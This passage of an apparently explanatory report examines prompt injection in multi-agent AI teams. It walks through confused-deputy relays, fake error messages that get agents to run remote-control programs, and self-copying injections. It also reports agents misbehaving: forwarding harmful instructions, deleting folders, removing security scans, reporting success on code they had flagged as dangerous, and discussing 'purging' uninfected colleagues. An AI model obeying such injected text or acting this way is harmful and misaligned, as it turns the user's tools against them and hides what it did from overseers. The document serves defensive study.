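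More importantly for prompt injection, the experimenters planted the attacker themselves and gave it standing instructions on what to defend and how to answer objections. An agent hijacked through a web page would still have its developer's legitimate instructions, and it might argue less persistently or return to its task after a round or two. The success rates therefore show what a determined attacker can do once it controls an agent, but they don't measure how often an injection would give it that control.

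### Whether language models really average

Abedini and colleagues fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to the probabilities the agents reported. It accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in them, depending on the model and dataset. When they fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, it accounted for 77% to 97%.

This is a good fit, but the test was fairly easy. Most groups settled within ten rounds, so simply predicting that the last three rounds would resemble the seventh would often have been right. The instructions also encouraged something like averaging. They told highly agreeable agents to shift by 70 to 80% when a peer offered any reasoning, and moderately agreeable ones to shift by 30 to 40% when a peer found a real flaw in their argument. Agents that follow such instructions will look like averaging agents even if they wouldn't have averaged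 without them.

Other experiments fit the theory less well. Yazici and colleagues had 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss subjects such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The agents usually reached near-agreement, about as fast as DeGroot's model predicted for their network. But the model's predictions of whether they would end up for, neutral or against were correct only 32% of the time, no better than chance. Groups tended to become negative about bitcoin and positive about veganism, even when most of their members had started on the other side.

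In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) compared several models of how opinions change in networks of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control. Adding attachment to starting opinions to the DeGroot model, as Friedkin and Johnsen did, hardly improved it. Adding a term that pulls every agent towards one opinion, which depends on the language model and the topic, cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. The weight on an agent's own starting opinion never exceeded 0.04, although the software kept reminding agents of their assigned stance.

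These results may conflict with the good fit less than they appear to. Probine and colleagues assigned starting opinions that the language model might not share. In the multiple-choice experiment, each honest agent started with the answer the model itself believed, so attachment to a starting answer would look the same as attachment to the model's own view. If the model's own view keeps agents from changing their answers, it will protect a team on questions the model can answer from its training, but it will do little when the question is a supplier's account number, about which the model has no view.

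*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) challenges the assumption that agents average their beliefs with their peers'. Dhayalkar measured how eight small open-weight models revised their belief in a claim after reading a peer's opinion, in 73,080 exchanges. If an agent moves from x to x′ after hearing a peer at y, the weight it has given the peer is (x′ − x)/(y − x). Averaging requires this weight to lie between 0 and 1, but the models sometimes moved past the peer's position (a weight above 1) or away from it (a negative weight). The weight also varied with the wording of the message, so two groups with identical networks could reach different conclusions.

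Dhayalkar simulated populations of 10,000 such agents and found that how well connected the network was explained almost none of the outcome. Groups based on four of the eight models became confident in false claims whatever the network. Despite the paper's title, this does not refute the hub's advantage, because good connections throughout a network are different from a persistent attacker at its centre. The measurements do make the exact shares doubtful, since the formulas used to calculate those shares assume that trust weights are fixed and never negative. The models tested had at most 9 billion parameters and were far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

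A different kind of model gives independent evidence that an agent's position in the network matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents playing a game in which pairs try to choose the same one of two words. The agents followed behaviour recorded in advance from four language models. Once the population had settled on a word, the researchers replaced some agents with ones that always chose the other word, and looked for the smallest share of replacements that would overturn the convention in half of the runs. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, the median share was 3% when the replacements held the hubs, 16% when they held random positions and 35% when they held the least connected positions. In a more even network, the corresponding medians were 6%, 13% and 15%.

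The order matches the averaging theory, but the number of agents an attacker must control usually does not. Three per cent of 10,000 is 300 agents, whereas in DeGroot's model a single agent that never changes its belief is enough. Agents that choose between words can ignore a small minority indefinitely, because a few mismatches do not change any agent's habit. The exceptions again appear to reflect the model's own preferences. When agents based on Llama had settled on the model's less preferred word, between 1 and 32 attackers were enough to overturn it for six of the nine word pairs.

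### The trade-off between stubbornness and agreement

If agents do behave roughly as the Friedkin–Johnsen model describes, making them more stubborn reduces an attacker's influence but also makes them worse at reaching agreement. If two honest leaves in a star start with different opinions, they permanently keep a fraction 1 − ψ of that difference, where ψ is the peer pull, whatever the hub says. An attacker at the hub controls a fraction ψ of each leaf's belief, so lowering ψ increases the lasting disagreement by as much as it reduces the attacker's influence. Lowering ψ from 0.6 to 0.3 halves the attacker's influence, but the leaves then keep 70% of their original disagreement instead of 40%.

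Some disagreement is useful because agents that hold to their prior beliefs can protect a group from its own errors as well as from an attacker. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examined how opinions change as four models pass them on in words. In groups that only averaged opinions, small distortions built up into a confident wrong consensus. When the same models kept returning to their prior beliefs, the group's final opinion stayed much closer to the correct one. A prior belief also gives an agent something to return to once an attacker is gone. But an agent that starts out wrong will resist correction for the same reason, and Abedini and colleagues note that a stubborn agent with poor judgement can distort the group's conclusion without any attack.

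The experiment partly supports the claim that stubbornness protects agents against attack. A hub attacker succeeded 80% of the time on average when the honest agents were instructed to be highly agreeable, and 51% when they were instructed to be moderately agreeable. The paper's table labels this trait stubbornness, but the level it gives for the attacker makes sense only if the trait is agreeableness. With GPT-5 mini in fully connected groups, the effect was reversed, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding against highly agreeable agents and 15.5% against moderately agreeable ones. This is probably because highly agreeable agents were instructed to shift even further when several peers agreed, which would make them hard for a lone attacker to sway in a group where most agents start out right.

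Honest agents also did better when instructed to argue for their own answers. Among moderately agreeable agents facing a hub attacker, instructions to be more persuasive cut the attacker's success rate from 0.58 to 0.43. The leaves in that test could hear only the attacker, so they cannot have persuaded one another. Having to argue for an answer may make an agent hold on to it more firmly, so this remedy, too, may work partly through stubbornness. The alternative is to lower the attacker's trust weight and leave the honest agents open to one another. Abedini and colleagues tried this with scores based on each agent's past accuracy. The scores helped in most of their tests but gave an attacker a reason to behave well until it had earned a high score.

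## How injected text works through a trusted agent

Injected text sometimes takes over a trusted agent's behaviour, and the compromised agent then serves the attacker while appearing to do its job. An attacker can also use a trusted agent without controlling it. The agent acts as an honest relay, which means it keeps doing its job and passes on what it has read. Recipients give the attacker's words more weight because a trusted agent repeats them.

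Suppose the web reader in the team of six opens a supplier's documentation and finds a false notice that customers must run a certain file before they can see the exchange-rate data. A compromised web reader might run the file itself, if it could, or recommend the supplier regardless of the user's criteria. An honest relay would report that, according to the supplier, customers have to run the file. This report is accurate, and the agent would pass a standard injection test because it obeyed nothing on the page. But the report still delivers the attacker's request to the orchestrator, in a message from another agent on the team.

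If a web reader reports, "The page says that customers must run the file", the orchestrator still has to judge whether to trust the page. If it drops the attribution and writes "customers must run the file", it makes the claim its own. The attribution is easy to cut because summaries are supposed to be short. Clearing a compromised agent's context and memory may be enough to restore it, but that wouldn't help with an agent that accurately relayed the page, because a fresh copy would read the same page and write the same report.

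### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where it put their debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to change that file, even though the user didn't. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority for a purpose someone else chose.

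The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to the file, but not on whose behalf it was writing. Teams of agents have the same gap. An orchestrator is allowed to assign work to the coder, and whoever wrote a web page is not. But if the orchestrator assigns work because of something on the page, the coder receives a valid assignment and can't tell that it originated there. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) applies Hardy's term "confused deputy" to subagents whose reports make an attacker's requests look like output from trusted agents.

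The false notice could pass through the team of six like this, without compromising any of the language models:

| Agent | What it does | What the rest of the team sees |
|---|---|---|
| Web reader | Reports the notice accurately, with the file's address | A report from the team's own web reader |
| Orchestrator | Treats the notice as an obstacle and tells the coder to run the file | A normal assignment |
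| Coder | Runs the file, which gives the attacker control of its computer, then connects the data to the website | Ordinary code changes |
| Reviewer | Finds nothing wrong with the changes | An approval |
| Finance agent | Pays the first invoice on the orchestrator's instruction | A completed payment |
| Memory keeper | Notes that this supplier's data require the file | Guidance for later tasks |

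When the orchestrator turns the report into an assignment, it leaves out the web page, since assignments describe the task and seldom include the source of the idea. The reviewer is the team's most trusted judge of code, but it checks changes to the firm's code, not the commands the coder ran while working. The coder is in the best position to stop the attack, by asking where the file came from, but it also has the most reason to defer to the orchestrator on that question.

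### The first careful measurement

Triedman and colleagues tested a similar attack on three open-source frameworks for building agent teams, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, using close to the default settings. A user asked the system to open a web page or a file. The page or file contained a fake error message whose suggested fix was to run a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The figures below are all for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and each is based on 60 runs, ten for each combination of three styles of error message and two wordings of the user's request.

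| Framework | How the team decides who acts next | Success through a web page | Success through a local file |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | Orchestrator with a written task ledger | 58% | 97% |
| AutoGen, Selector | Orchestrator without a ledger | 65% | 95% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | Fixed order | 73% | 87% |
| CrewAI | Default orchestrator | 62% | 68% |
| MetaGPT | Data Interpreter, which runs code in a notebook | 90% | 8% |

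The web attack in this table first led the system to download a second file. When the web page itself contained the program, AutoGen teams using GPT-4o executed it in only 27% to 37% of runs.

When users asked GPT-4o outright for the same kind of program, it refused 72% of the time and never ran one. Three older injection texts succeeded against the frameworks in at most 1% of runs. The false error message worked because agents exchange both the content the user wants and reports on how the work is going. An orchestrator uses these reports to decide what happens next, and a useful orchestrator looks for a way around an obstacle. Triedman and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of attack from indirect prompt injection. Under OpenAI's broader definition, it is still indirect injection, but it targets how the agents coordinate instead of whether one agent follows instructions.

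The attack succeeded even when individual agents objected. In one AutoGen run, the coder refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it. A third agent then ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the coding agent to run it. An agent's refusal protects a team only if the other agents learn of it and treat it as final.

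The orchestrator does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the web attack succeeded more often in the round-robin arrangement, where no agent assigns work, than with either of AutoGen's orchestrators. It seems to be enough that an agent believes another agent's account of an obstacle and that some agent in the group can run programs. The orchestrator still made a difference in CrewAI, where the researchers also tried to steal personal data through a local file. They succeeded in 37% or 65% of runs with GPT-4o as orchestrator, depending on the subagents' model, and in 23% or 42% with the weaker GPT-4o mini. This is probably because a better orchestrator carries out long sequences of steps more reliably, including an attacker's.

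The paper reports that malicious web pages succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average across the four models tested, depending on the framework and orchestrator. However, it appears to have switched AutoGen's web page averages with its local file averages, and its detailed results give a range of 49% to 77% instead. These rates are for systems that had already opened the malicious content, and the models date from 2024.

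### An attacker who starts outside the team

Triedman and colleagues placed malicious content where the system would encounter it directly and let it reach whichever agent could run code. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had the attacker target a specific, better-protected agent, which could change files and run commands but took messages only from other agents. The attacker knew nothing in advance about the team's agents or how they were connected. It could send questions to the team's public interface, read the final answers, and plant text or images where an exposed agent would find them.

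The attacker first sent innocent-looking requests that asked every agent handling them to add its name and role to a list. It used the answers to map the team, and the maps scored 0.94 on average, where 1 means that every agent and link is correct. It then chose a route to the execution agent and wrapped its instruction in layers, each suited to the role of one agent on the route. Each agent in between followed an instruction to send the text onwards, so these agents were closer to compromised agents than to honest relays.

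The researchers tested three frameworks, five network shapes and three models. They did 50 runs for each combination of framework, network shape, model, task and attacker's aim. Success rates ranged from 40% to 78%. The table gives averages calculated from the detailed results. A harmless diversion might be running an irrelevant diagnostic command, and a harmful action might be deleting files.

| Network | Harmless diversion | Harmful action |
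|---|---|---|
| Star | 67% | 61% |
| Tree | 65% | 57% |
| Ring | 61% | 53% |
| Chain | 59% | 49% |
| Mesh, with many cross-links | 55% | 48% |

The star performed worst even though the attack entered through an exposed agent and had to pass through others. In the opinion experiments by Abedini and colleagues, an attacker at a leaf of a star was the least effective because the hub weighed its claim against those of four honest neighbours. But the hub doesn't average instructions this way; it either forwards an instruction or doesn't, and the attacker needs it to reach only one agent. A star is therefore much better at diluting a leaf's opinions than at blocking its requests.

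Intermediate agents seem to have stopped only about a quarter of the harmful instructions that reached them. Exposed agents passed on harmful instructions in 74% of runs on average, and 54% of runs ended in the harmful action.

Knowing the team's layout mattered far more. With GPT-4o, harmful actions succeeded in 40% to 54% of runs when the attacker knew the layout, and in 2% to 8% when it did not. Two established attacks that worked on single agents up to 77% of the time never made a team carry out a harmful action. The high figures thus apply to teams that an attacker can question at length, such as a public customer-service system. An attacker who plants text in a page without ever having dealt with the firm's agents is much less likely to succeed, at least against teams whose layout is hard to guess.

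Liang and colleagues also attacked local copies of two popular applications, a research assistant with eight agents and a trading system with twelve. They reached their goal in 17 of 20 scenarios, with up to ten rounds of revision per scenario. In two of the three failures, the attacker's text ended up in a saved file that no agent read again. In the third, the input was mostly numbers in a table, which left little room for instructions. That failure supports restricting agents' reports to fixed fields.

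*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives a broader list of 14 threat routes: three through the user's input, four through tool results, four through messages between agents and three through manipulation of the orchestrator. Paul and Nandy tested all 14 on a team with an orchestrator and agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Overall, 31.2% of injections succeeded, compared with 43% of those through tool results. Two thirds of the agents went beyond their assigned role in at least one test, even with warnings in their instructions.

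In one of their scenarios, a tool result compromises the trusted compliance agent, leading it to approve a request it should have rejected. The orchestrator sends the approval on without rechecking it. The other agents defer to the compliance agent because its job is to catch bad requests, so no later agent repeats its work.

Newer models were not safer in the study by Liang and colleagues. Harmful actions succeeded in 46% of runs with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, 53% with a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and 62% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Liang and colleagues attributed Claude's higher rate to its greater readiness to follow well-structured instructions. Both this study and Paul and Nandy's predate the leading models of late 2026, which resist single injections far better, so compromised agents should become rarer. The improvement may do less to stop uncompromised agents from passing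 on false notices, because an agent that accurately reports a false notice has not failed the kind of test on which those models improved.

### Cases in deployed software

Security researchers have found the same weakness in products and projects in everyday use. The published cases are demonstrations, with no reported harm to a victim.

**Google's Agent Development Kit** is free software for building agents, and its maintainers used agents to help run its public code repository. One agent sorted pull requests, which are code changes anyone may propose. More powerful agents started work only after a comment from a maintainer or another trusted account. Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, showed that text in a pull request could lead the sorting agent to post such a comment. The comment passed the check because the sorting agent wrote through a user account with collaborator status.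 As with Hardy's compiler, the system checked who was making the request but not on whose behalf it was made.

Lisichkin, who works at Pillar Security, tested the attack in a copy of Google's setup. The model ignored the planted request at first, but complied once the request looked like a normal step under the project's guidelines. The more powerful agent could then run commands and expose an access token. An attacker could use the token to edit other people's comments and fake a record of review and approval. A maintainer would still have had to accept the malicious code, so Google paid no reward for the June 2026 report, but it tightened the repository's security.

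Three days after that report, Pillar reported a similar flaw in a newly added pair of agents. The first analysed problems that outsiders had described and could trigger the second, which wrote fixes and held long-lived credentials. Google removed the workflows and said that any such code would have gone through internal review before entering its codebase. Pillar had also logged other people's attempts to inject instructions in the repository.

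ServiceNow sells software that companies use to track support requests and other internal work. By default, its AI agents could find and recruit one another when they could not finish a task alone. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni set up an agent that sorted support tickets and another that could read and change records. A user with few permissions then planted instructions in a ticket. When an administrator asked the sorting agent to handle it, that agent recruited the stronger one, which copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket. The agents acted with the administrator's permissions, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

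In other tests, the agents gave the attacker's account administrator rights. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello also told The Hacker News (2025) in November that this was expected behaviour under the default settings, not a bug in the AI. Companies can address the problem by changing the settings so that a person must approve each powerful action, and so that agents that read outsiders' text are in a separate team from agents that change records.

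Agents from different companies increasingly connect through two shared standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another (Trent, 2026, *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*). When a request passes through both, the last system to receive it may not be able to tell who authorized it.

In October 2026, researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated attacks that cross from one protocol to another, which he calls "protocol pivoting". In *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, Antipov (2026) writes that an injection enters one component and passes to the next as an ordinary work request, which is checked less strictly because it comes from inside. The MCP server at the end of the chain may hold passwords and have access to internal systems.

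Mohiuddin also found a more conventional flaw in several MCP servers, which let an attacker choose which addresses the server contacted. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the vector-database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city among those that fixed it. Google rated the flaw in its server 8 out of 10 for severity. A server with this flaw is a confused deputy in Hardy's original sense. A software update can repair it, but updating one server cannot stop agents from trusting each other's requests too readily.

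### Labels that survive a summary

In all these cases, the agent or program that finally acted had no information about where the request came from. One defence is to give each piece of text a provenance label that stays attached as agents rewrite the text. A language model can't reliably do this itself because it may drop the label along with other details. Cerruti and colleagues' experiments on memory showed how easily a model turns a record into a permission. Ordinary software around the model has to apply the label, whatever the model writes.

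A simple rule treats everything an agent writes as no more trustworthy than the least trusted text in its context window:

label(output) = min{label(text) : text in the context window}

Suppose the user's words have a trust rating of 3, the firm's own records 2 and outside text 1. The web reader's report gets a 1 because it draws on outside text. The orchestrator's assignment to the coder also gets a 1 because it draws on that report, however confidently it is phrased. The coder's software can then refuse to run any program on the basis of an assignment rated 1. This rule works the same way whether or not the web reader is compromised.

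The weakness of this labelling scheme is that low labels spread. Once the orchestrator has read one web page, everything it writes until its context is cleared gets a low label of 1, including a payment the user requested in person. The finance agent must then refuse legitimate work or make exceptions. Labelling individual values, such as an account number, instead of whole messages reduces the problem, but the software must keep those values apart from the text the orchestrator reads.

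Signing messages is easier, but a cryptographic signature only proves which agent sent a message. An honest agent that relays an attacker's words will sign them too. Signatures help in that case only if they form a chain back to the original web page. Paul and Nandy report that signing messages and recording their provenance cut successful injections between agents by 91%. Cleaning text whenever it passed from one agent to another cut indirect injections by 78%. If that reduction applies to the 43% success rate for injections through tool results, more than 9% of those attempts would still succeed.

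When limits on each agent's tools and a monitor for unusual messages were also in place, the overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. The tool limits removed every route by which an agent had gained extra permissions. Paul and Nandy warn that attackers who adapt can beat the best single defences more than 85% of the time, and that every known approach gives up some security, usefulness or speed.

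Liang and colleagues measured some of these drawbacks in their own defence, T-Guard. It looks for mismatches between what an exposed agent received and what it wrote, and restricts agents that appear unreliable. In a test with GPT-4o, T-Guard blocked 94.8% of attacks but reduced the number of requests the system could handle by 8.2%, or 11.2% under heavy load. It also wrongly flagged about 3.5% of harmless inputs. Half the inputs in that test were attacks. If only one in a thousand were, T-Guard would raise about 37 false alarms for every attack it caught, and people might soon start ignoring its alerts.

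### Keeping outside text from choosing actions

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, separates planning from reading instead of trying to recognise attacks. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. Another model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and returns particular values, such as a price. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a written policy before each tool call. The planning model never receives the outside text, so nothing in that text can add a step to the program.

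With this design, the false notice in the supplier's documentation would probably have no effect. The program might use the reading model to extract the data's address and the price format. It would not include a step to run an unknown file, and no downstream agent could add one just because another agent reported an obstacle.

Triedman and colleagues point out that agent teams are valuable largely because they can try another approach when something fails, and a plan fixed in advance takes away part of that ability. If the supplier really did require customers to install a program, the team would have to stop and ask the user. The small drop in completed tasks with Multi-CaMeL doesn't show the full effect on performance, because the agents it was compared with already had individual safeguards, which may themselves reduce performance.

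CaMeL is also better at controlling which actions an agent takes than at ensuring that the information behind them is true. A web page can't make the team pay an invoice that the user never mentioned, but it can supply a false account number for an invoice that the user did mention. The software records that the number came from a web page, and a strict policy would accept account numbers only from the user or the firm's own records. But the firm in the example asked its agents to find a new supplier and pay it. Unless a person confirms the account, the policy must either block that task or accept a number that an attacker may have written.

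## Injected text that copies itself from agent to agent

When the web reader in the team of six passes on a supplier's false notice, the notice spreads only through the team's ordinary work. A self-copying injection, by contrast, contains two instructions: to take an action the attacker wants, such as deleting a folder, and to put the whole text where other agents will read it. An agent that follows the second instruction is infected and becomes a new source of the injection.

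A message relayed once has no such second part. If the orchestrator turns the notice into an assignment, the request goes no further than the coder. The layered instructions that Liang and colleagues used went further, but along a route that the attacker had mapped in advance. With a self-copying injection, the attacker doesn't need to know the route, because each infected agent sends the injection to whichever agents it deals with. The injection can also reinfect an agent that has already been cleaned.

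### The first demonstrations

Researchers demonstrated three attacks of this kind in 2024. Morris II, named after a program that spread across the early internet in 1988, appeared in March. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes it as a "zero-click" worm, meaning it spreads without the victim clicking on anything. It spread between the email assistants of different users, each of whom had only one agent.

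The second, Agent Smith, used an image instead of text. Xiangming Gu and colleagues altered an image to make agents produce harmful output and to make each agent's memory search likely to select it for the next conversation. They simulated up to a million agents talking in random pairs, starting with the image in one agent's memory. Whether this counts as self-copying depends on the definition, because ordinary software retrieved and sent the image, and the model didn't have to follow an instruction to copy it.

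The third attack put the copying instruction in the text itself. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, wrote text instructing each agent to abandon its task, do a job suited to its tools, add any useful data to a shared note and pass everything on. They compared it with a version that made the first agent repeat a command to the second but contained no instruction to copy it further.

When all agents saw the full message history, copying made scams, malware links and false content 13.92% more successful with GPT-4o and 209% more successful with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was less useful for stealing data, which required several agents to cooperate. In teams of more than three agents, injected text that didn't copy itself did better by an average of 8.48%, probably because copying gave each agent another chance to make a mistake. But when agents saw only part of the history, text that didn't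 copy itself rarely got past the second agent. Copying therefore helps an attacker most when the target is several agents away.

Lee and Tiwari also put 10 to 50 agents in a simulated town where they talked in random pairs. It took an average of 4.7 turns to infect every agent in the smallest town and about 10.7 in the largest. They describe the spread as more efficient in larger populations, because the number of turns grew more slowly than the number of agents. This would be expected of any infection that multiplies, since each newly infected agent helps to spread it.

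### Six coding agents

The most thorough recent test comes from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026). The team, which included Anthropic staff, studied ideas and goals that spread because the agents that adopt them persuade others to do the same. They used an automated search to produce the infectious texts, in which a language model altered a pool of candidates over several generations, guided by scores for how well each one spread.

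In the first experiment, six agents with no distinct roles took programming tasks from a shared queue. They could edit files, run commands, send each other private messages and write to a memory file. One agent started with the infectious text as its standing instructions and could only send messages. Each agent had 30 turns.

The researchers judged infection by what the agents chose to save in their memory files. Near the end, each agent received a warning that it was about to lose its context and had one more turn to update its file. A language model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, which required the file to clearly advocate the idea, counted as infection. This strict test can miss agents that pass an idea on without saving it to memory. DeepSeek V3.2 scored as uninfected by one idea, apparently because it used its memory file poorly.

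The texts promoted the welfare of AI systems and of whales, the dominance of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. The welfare texts spread more easily than the others. The AI supremacy text infected teams running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

Infected agents sometimes abandoned their work. In one run, agents based on Haiku began designing software to translate whale calls. In the AI supremacy runs with Gemini, agents often wrote scripts to spread the text or keep it in place, and discussed "purging" colleagues that had not joined. An agent sent commands over the network in only one of the 20 trials, to probe the cloud service it was running on.

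The spread was much weaker when the infected agent could write to only one colleague, which could write to the other four. That colleague often adopted the idea but did not infect the rest. The texts had evolved in teams where the first agent could message everyone, so the search had never rewarded them for spreading through a second agent. The second experiment suggests that this weakness is not inherent.

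### A chain of agents with wiped contexts

In the second experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues imitated a large, loose network in which agents meet briefly and then forget the conversation. Two agents exchanged messages for one session, and then the software wiped their contexts and kept only their files. Each agent's files included an identity file, which describes the agent's character and goals and which the agent can rewrite. The software adds this file to the agent's standing instructions at the start of every session.

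The first agent had the infectious text in its identity file and met several clean agents separately. Each agent it infected then met other clean agents, and so on for up to ten steps. A new agent counted as infected if its files reflected the text's content and contained instructions likely to make it spread the text.

The ideas from the first experiment did poorly here. Some kept spreading but lost their meaning. One text about American dominance turned into a remark that the agents depended on their Linux computers. The researchers then evolved new texts on two-step chains, and some of these kept their content and continued to spread over many steps. The most stable ones included an instruction to copy part of the text word for word.

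Texts containing instructions to take a concrete action also spread well. The four actions were advertising a cryptocurrency in a text file, secretly marking the files in a software project, deleting a user's files, and downloading and running an unknown script. The texts for all four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, at a nearly constant rate from one step to the next. A text meant to steal secrets failed completely on Haiku.

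Where an agent saved the text made a large difference to whether it infected the next agent:

| Where the infected agent kept the text | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Did not pass the text on properly | Next agent did not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

An agent that saved the injected text in an ordinary file often overlooked it in the next session. Developers could therefore reduce spread a good deal by not letting agents rewrite their own standing instructions.

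Susceptibility also depended on the model, but more capable models were not reliably more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the text in its own identity file, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. GPT-5.4, which had resisted the AI supremacy text in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action texts as the smaller Haiku. All of these models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

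Agents with an empty identity file were easier to infect than agents with tasks to do. But the tasks helped mostly by distracting infected agents, which worked on their project files instead of passing the text on. Telling agents that they were on a social network also reduced infection, because they then treated the messages as less trustworthy.

The most effective defence was a single paragraph in the identity file warning about patterns of thought that spread themselves. It made agents almost completely immune, even after the researchers tried to evolve texts that could overcome it. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to remove the text from their files, so the protection spread. A warning like this adds almost no overhead, but it could make subagents suspicious of an orchestrator's legitimate requests to pass something on.

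The results probably overstate the danger in open networks, because the researchers selected the texts that spread best. In their local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the same search found no text that spread through posts. The search worked moderately well on Gemini 3 Flash, but only with the help of a conventional computer virus that overwrote the agent's identity file. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts at self-spreading text, but none was very successful.

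### Copying in commercial systems

The texts in those experiments were open requests for agents to join a cause or follow a protocol. OpenAI has since found injections that disguise the copying as routine office work. On September 25, 2026, the company published a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist", about attacks that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, had found in June. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the discovery while training GPT-5.6, when it gave GPT-Red the extra goal of making the target repeat the injections somewhere that others could read them.

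In the simplest case, a user asked an agent to answer an email about a training session. Hidden text in the email instructed the agent to reply in Spanish and to quote the entire message at the end, supposedly because a scheduling system needed it. The agent did both, so its reply contained the hidden text. Many mail programs quote the original message by default, so such copying is hard to recognise as suspicious.

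Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, describes the other cases:

| Simulated tool | What the agent did for the attacker | Where it copied the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Replied in Spanish | Its reply |
| File system | Deleted a folder of reports after a fake system warning | A new file |
| Code | Removed a security scan from a build script after a fake note about earlier work | Code comments |
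| Slack, a workplace chat service | Followed a series of messages and sent some of its own | A new post |

The email and file cases targeted research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and the Slack case targeted GPT-5.5. All the tools were simulated, and OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations. Its examples show one agent copying an injection, but they don't show a second agent reading the copy and making another, and they give no rate for such later steps.

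OpenAI published the finding because it considered the type of attack new, although Morris II had spread between email assistants two years earlier. The more novel part is that an automated attacker found the attack when asked, in models that OpenAI had trained to resist injections. OpenAI now includes self-copying among GPT-Red's goals when it trains new models.

Researchers outside the company have found the same weakness in finished products. In December 2025, OpenAI fixed a flaw that let hidden commands spread from one ChatGPT user to others through connected services such as email, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. In July 2026, Håkon Måløy reported a self-copying injection in Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. If a user gave Copilot an infected document as source material for a new one, Copilot could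 alter the new document and copy the hidden instructions into it. The new document could then infect others even if the original was gone.

According to Måløy's own account, *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026), Microsoft had 144 days to respond before publication, after two extensions. Willison noted the next day that no measure yet covered the whole class of attack. Nobody has reported any of these attacks spreading among real victims.

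### The reproduction number

Whether copies multiply or die out depends on the reproduction number, R, which epidemiologists use for diseases. R is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects before it loses the infection, when nearly all the others are still clean. If R is 2, one infected agent leads to two, then four, then eight. If R is 0.5, the outbreak shrinks at every step and reaches an average of two agents in total, including the first.

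If an infected agent meets m clean agents and infects each with probability p, then

R = m × p

so the infection grows when m is greater than 1/p. Papadopoulos and colleagues give this rule for their chain. Combining the two rows of their results gives an average p of 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17, or about 0.50. An infected agent would then need to meet more than two clean agents before someone cleaned its files. That is a low bar for an agent that talks to others all day, but only if it runs on a susceptible model and has no warning.

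In Lee and Tiwari's simulated town, agents recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model had rated them. The injection spread through the town when it included text that raised its own importance rating. Without that text, agents stopped recalling the injection, and the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

Agent Smith's authors wrote the same idea as a formula. Let c be the share of agents that are infected, β the chance that an infected agent infects a clean partner to whom it sends an image, and δ the chance per round that an infected agent recovers. Agents meet in random pairs, and in each pair only one agent sends an image. The change in c per round is then

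βc(1 − c)/2 − δc

When c is small, the infection grows if β/2 is greater than δ, so R is β/(2δ). Growth stops when the infected share reaches 1 − 1/R. With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, for instance, R is 4 and the infection levels off at 75% of the agents.

### How a hub changes the threshold

Random pairing gives every agent the same number of contacts, which is not true of a team with an orchestrator. For a fixed network, let β be the chance per round that an infected agent infects a given clean neighbour, and keep δ for recovery. While few agents are infected, the chance x_i that agent i is infected follows approximately

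x_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) x_i(t) + β Σ_j A_ij x_j(t)

Here A is the contact matrix, in which A_ij is 1 if agents i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the factor by which repeated multiplication by A eventually increases the total. The infection grows only if βλ is greater than δ, or

β/δ > 1/λ

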